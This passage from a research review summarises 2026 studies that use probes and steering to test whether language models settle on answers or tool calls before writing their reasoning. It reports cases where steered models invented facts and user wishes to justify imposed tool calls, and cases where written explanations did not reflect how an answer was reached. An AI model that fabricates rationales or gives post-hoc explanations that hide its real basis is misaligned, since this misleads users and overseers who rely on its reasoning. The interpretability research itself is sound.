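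Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the explanation against the patient's symptoms and may find it useful, but will not learn from it that the model relied on resemblance. The doctor will therefore have no warning when a patient with a different illness resembles those earlier cases.

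## Is the decision made before the reasoning is written?

The doctor in that example reads an explanation that the model wrote for a diagnosis it had already reached. Several studies from 2026 look for such post-hoc reasoning by trying to read a model's decision from its activations before it has written anything. A decision that can be read this early did not come from written reasoning, but it need not have come from covert simulation either. The corridor agent also decides before it moves, and it does so by looking up "right" in a table, without predicting anything. Most of these experiments address only when a model decides, not how.

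### Tool calls that a probe can foresee

Language model agents can call tools, which are outside programs such as a web search or a calculator. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose between calling a tool and replying in text. They used two sets of test requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests need a tool, while others cannot be met with the tools available.

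The researchers recorded the activations just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool. They scored the probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple interpretation. Pick one case at random that ended in a tool call and one that did not:

AUROC = P(the probe gives the tool-call case the higher score)

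Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases.

The decision then became harder to read, with the score dipping about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning before returning almost to 1 by the end. The readings before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80 per cent of cases, and the later reading nearly always matched what the model did. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, the reading changed while the model was writing. Some of these changes may be probe errors, but in others the reasoning may have changed the decision.

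*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that similar probes could decode the decision to call a tool from most layers and token positions in nearly every model tested.

### Imposing a decision

To test whether the early signal affects what the models do, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered them towards a tool call or away from one. The table gives the share of decisions, out of 100 held-out requests in each case, that flipped under the strongest steering.

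| Model and requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because GLM's activations on BFCL were much larger and the researchers steered harder there to compensate. As a control, they steered with an unrelated direction of similar size, one that separates "true" from "false" in a set of logic problems. This flipped no decisions, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the other flips.

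In all eight cases in the table, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average for requests where steering flipped the decision than for those where the decision held. When the researchers suppressed Qwen's calls on When2Call, for example, the averages were 537 and 208 tokens. Steering may mainly have changed decisions that were already close.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and without steering the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it first noted that the request was about playing music, not volume. It then reasoned that the user might mean the volume tool after all, concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

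Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. For Qwen's induced calls on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 flipped cases. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. Suppressing calls more often produced hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model reasoned about whether it needed the state as well as the city, then asked for more details. Models also invent reasons for answers suggested by a hint, but here the researchers imposed the choice themselves.

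### Easy questions and hard ones

Models tend to settle on an answer earlier when the task requires less written reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models follow instructions but were not trained as reasoning models. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes for its final answer scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and 0.993 on judging whether an action is socially acceptable. They scored 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the most.

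The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where 52 per cent changed. This is better evidence of post-hoc reasoning than a probe score, because it shows that the models usually gave the same answer without the text. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, 52 to 78 per cent of answers about anachronisms changed. Misleading reasoning could therefore override an answer that was readable in advance, even on a task where the models did not need their written reasoning.

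In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: a probe on the activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and another language model that read only the text. They call reasoning performative when the first two methods can identify the answer well before the third. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in a shorter account, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, that the term does not imply deception.

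On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, probes could often identify the answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For R1, the average gap between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227 respectively, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been performative.

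Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the answers of the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model early in the reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted the answer with over 90 per cent confidence before R1 began writing. By contrast, when R1 was asked what a line of Python would print, it first leaned towards the answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. R1 then considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. So later reasoning can reverse a leaning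 even after the probe has detected it with high confidence.

R1 also reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation less than half as often in responses where the probe stayed above 90 per cent throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the others). But the steps where it did so did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer, to find where the answer settles. They excluded cases in which the model was right without any reasoning, so their results do not show how often reasoning is unnecessary. Confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Its position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the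 tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent if they came after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because when they changed numbers before the boundary they also removed the later text, which might have let the model correct the errors. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72 per cent of runs. The later text therefore added little to the answer, but altering enough of it could still change the answer.

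An agent choosing moves in a grid also settled late. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the agent, gpt-oss-20b, as it reasoned and forced it to choose one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the last quarter, it was 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. Where the reasoning later contained an explicit choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier, with a median lead of 523.

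### Rollout, habit or wording

Suppose a probe correctly predicts that a model will call a tool. The model may have predicted what the tool would return, compared that result with replying in text, and chosen the call. It may instead have a learned habit of calling tools on similar prompts. Or the probe may have detected features of the prompt that are enough to predict the outcome, whether or not the model has decided.

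*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a habit of calling tools. The researchers mainly studied Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off, using coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss". The model's average probability of starting with a tool call was 0.85 after a neutral request and 0.004 after a request for discussion or analysis. When the researchers removed everything around the request except the template showing how to format a tool call, the probability was close to 1 for both. The template seems to create a strong tendency to call a tool, which some requests then suppress.

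Gong and colleagues traced part of the suppression to particular features. Disabling the five with the largest effect raised the share of analysis requests on which the model called a tool from zero to 25.5 per cent. This resembles the account of silent speech in which the brain prepares a command and then holds it back. But the features concern whether to call a tool, and nothing in the experiment represents what the tool would return. The researchers found the same general pattern in seven models, including Qwen3-4B, one of the two that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied. The pattern may not fully describe what happens when Qwen3-4B reasons in writing first.

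The wording of a prompt can also make a decision easy to predict. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, in a task where a model decides whether to intervene or abstain. The probes did only modestly better than this classifier before the reasoning but much better after it, which suggests that much of the information about the decision arose during the reasoning.

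The same comparison would be useful for tool calls. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so no sensible call is possible. In BFCL, requests that need a tool come from one collection and requests that need no tool come from another, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the collection. Steering shows that what the probe detects has some influence on the decision, but not how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the decision itself.

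Running the same prompt repeatedly would provide another check, because the model's activations before its first word are the same each time, apart from small rounding differences. If the model calls a tool in six runs out of ten, no probe on those activations could tell the six from the four, because the runs diverge only once the program starts sampling tokens. For such a request, the model may have a tendency before it writes, but not yet a fixed decision.

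On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token identified R1's answer at most 31.85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their successful probes combined activations from many tokens and averaged 87.98 per cent on the recall questions. However, a more flexible probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. The forced answers are a useful check because the model produces them, but it may have worked them out only when asked.

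### Does a flip show that the text was idle?

Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. Steering could therefore have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the decision. In the "Baby Shark" case, the sentence suggesting that the user might mean the volume tool may have helped cause the call it seems to justify.

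Qwen's results without written reasoning suggest that the text did contribute to the decision. On When2Call, the strongest steering suppressed 18 per cent of calls without written reasoning and 49 per cent with it, and induced calls in 29 per cent of cases without it and 62 per cent with it. If the text had no effect, one might expect similar rates in both conditions. However, when a model writes more, more of its tokens are steered, which could explain some of the difference.

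In the grid, the written reasoning clearly influenced the choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave the move matching the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move matching the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second most likely move always switched the model's preference when its confidence in the eventual move was below 0.7. When that confidence was 0.95 or more, the sentence switched the preference in 62.5 per cent of cases.

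Cox and colleagues see evidence that a model can reach an answer without relying on its written reasoning. Under steering, their models sometimes stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. For example, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were, so the text evidently did not produce the answer. But the researchers were still steering when the model answered, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge also found 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, so some of the steering probably damaged the reasoning in general.

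The same method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, even for anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning. Or the method may not suit this model's architecture, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering experiments for that reason.

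To separate the two routes, researchers could save the reasoning that a model writes with and without steering, then have the model make its final choice after each text, again with and without steering. If the unsteered model makes the tool call after the steered text, steering affects the choice through the text. If the steered model makes the call after the unsteered text, steering also affects the choice without changing the text. A further test would steer only at the last token of the prompt, which would change the state that the probe reads without steering every later step.

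### From early commitment to simulation

On the five-step scale, a probe that predicts a tool call supports claim 1, that the activations carry information about a later output. Steering adds some support for claim 2, though it may create a new decision instead of changing an existing one. Claim 3 requires a predicted result, such as the song starting to play or the volume going up, and none of these studies tested for one. The corridor agent with the memorised table would produce the same pattern, and if it had to write a reason before each move, that reason would be post hoc.

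The evidence for post-hoc reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for simulation. It is strongest where the answer can be read from the model before it writes its reasoning and stays the same when that text is removed, as with the anachronisms. A model can do these tasks by recall or recognition. In the grid, where a good move depends on what comes after it, the model's preference was weak until it had written a good deal. We would expect quick decisions from habit, as in rats that have mastered a maze.

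A short rollout could produce an early decision, because the model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it writes a word. A late decision doesn't count against covert simulation either, since a model could predict the results of a few moves between written sentences. To tell a rollout from a habit, researchers would have to look for the predicted results themselves, for example by running the lever test with two tools instead of levers.
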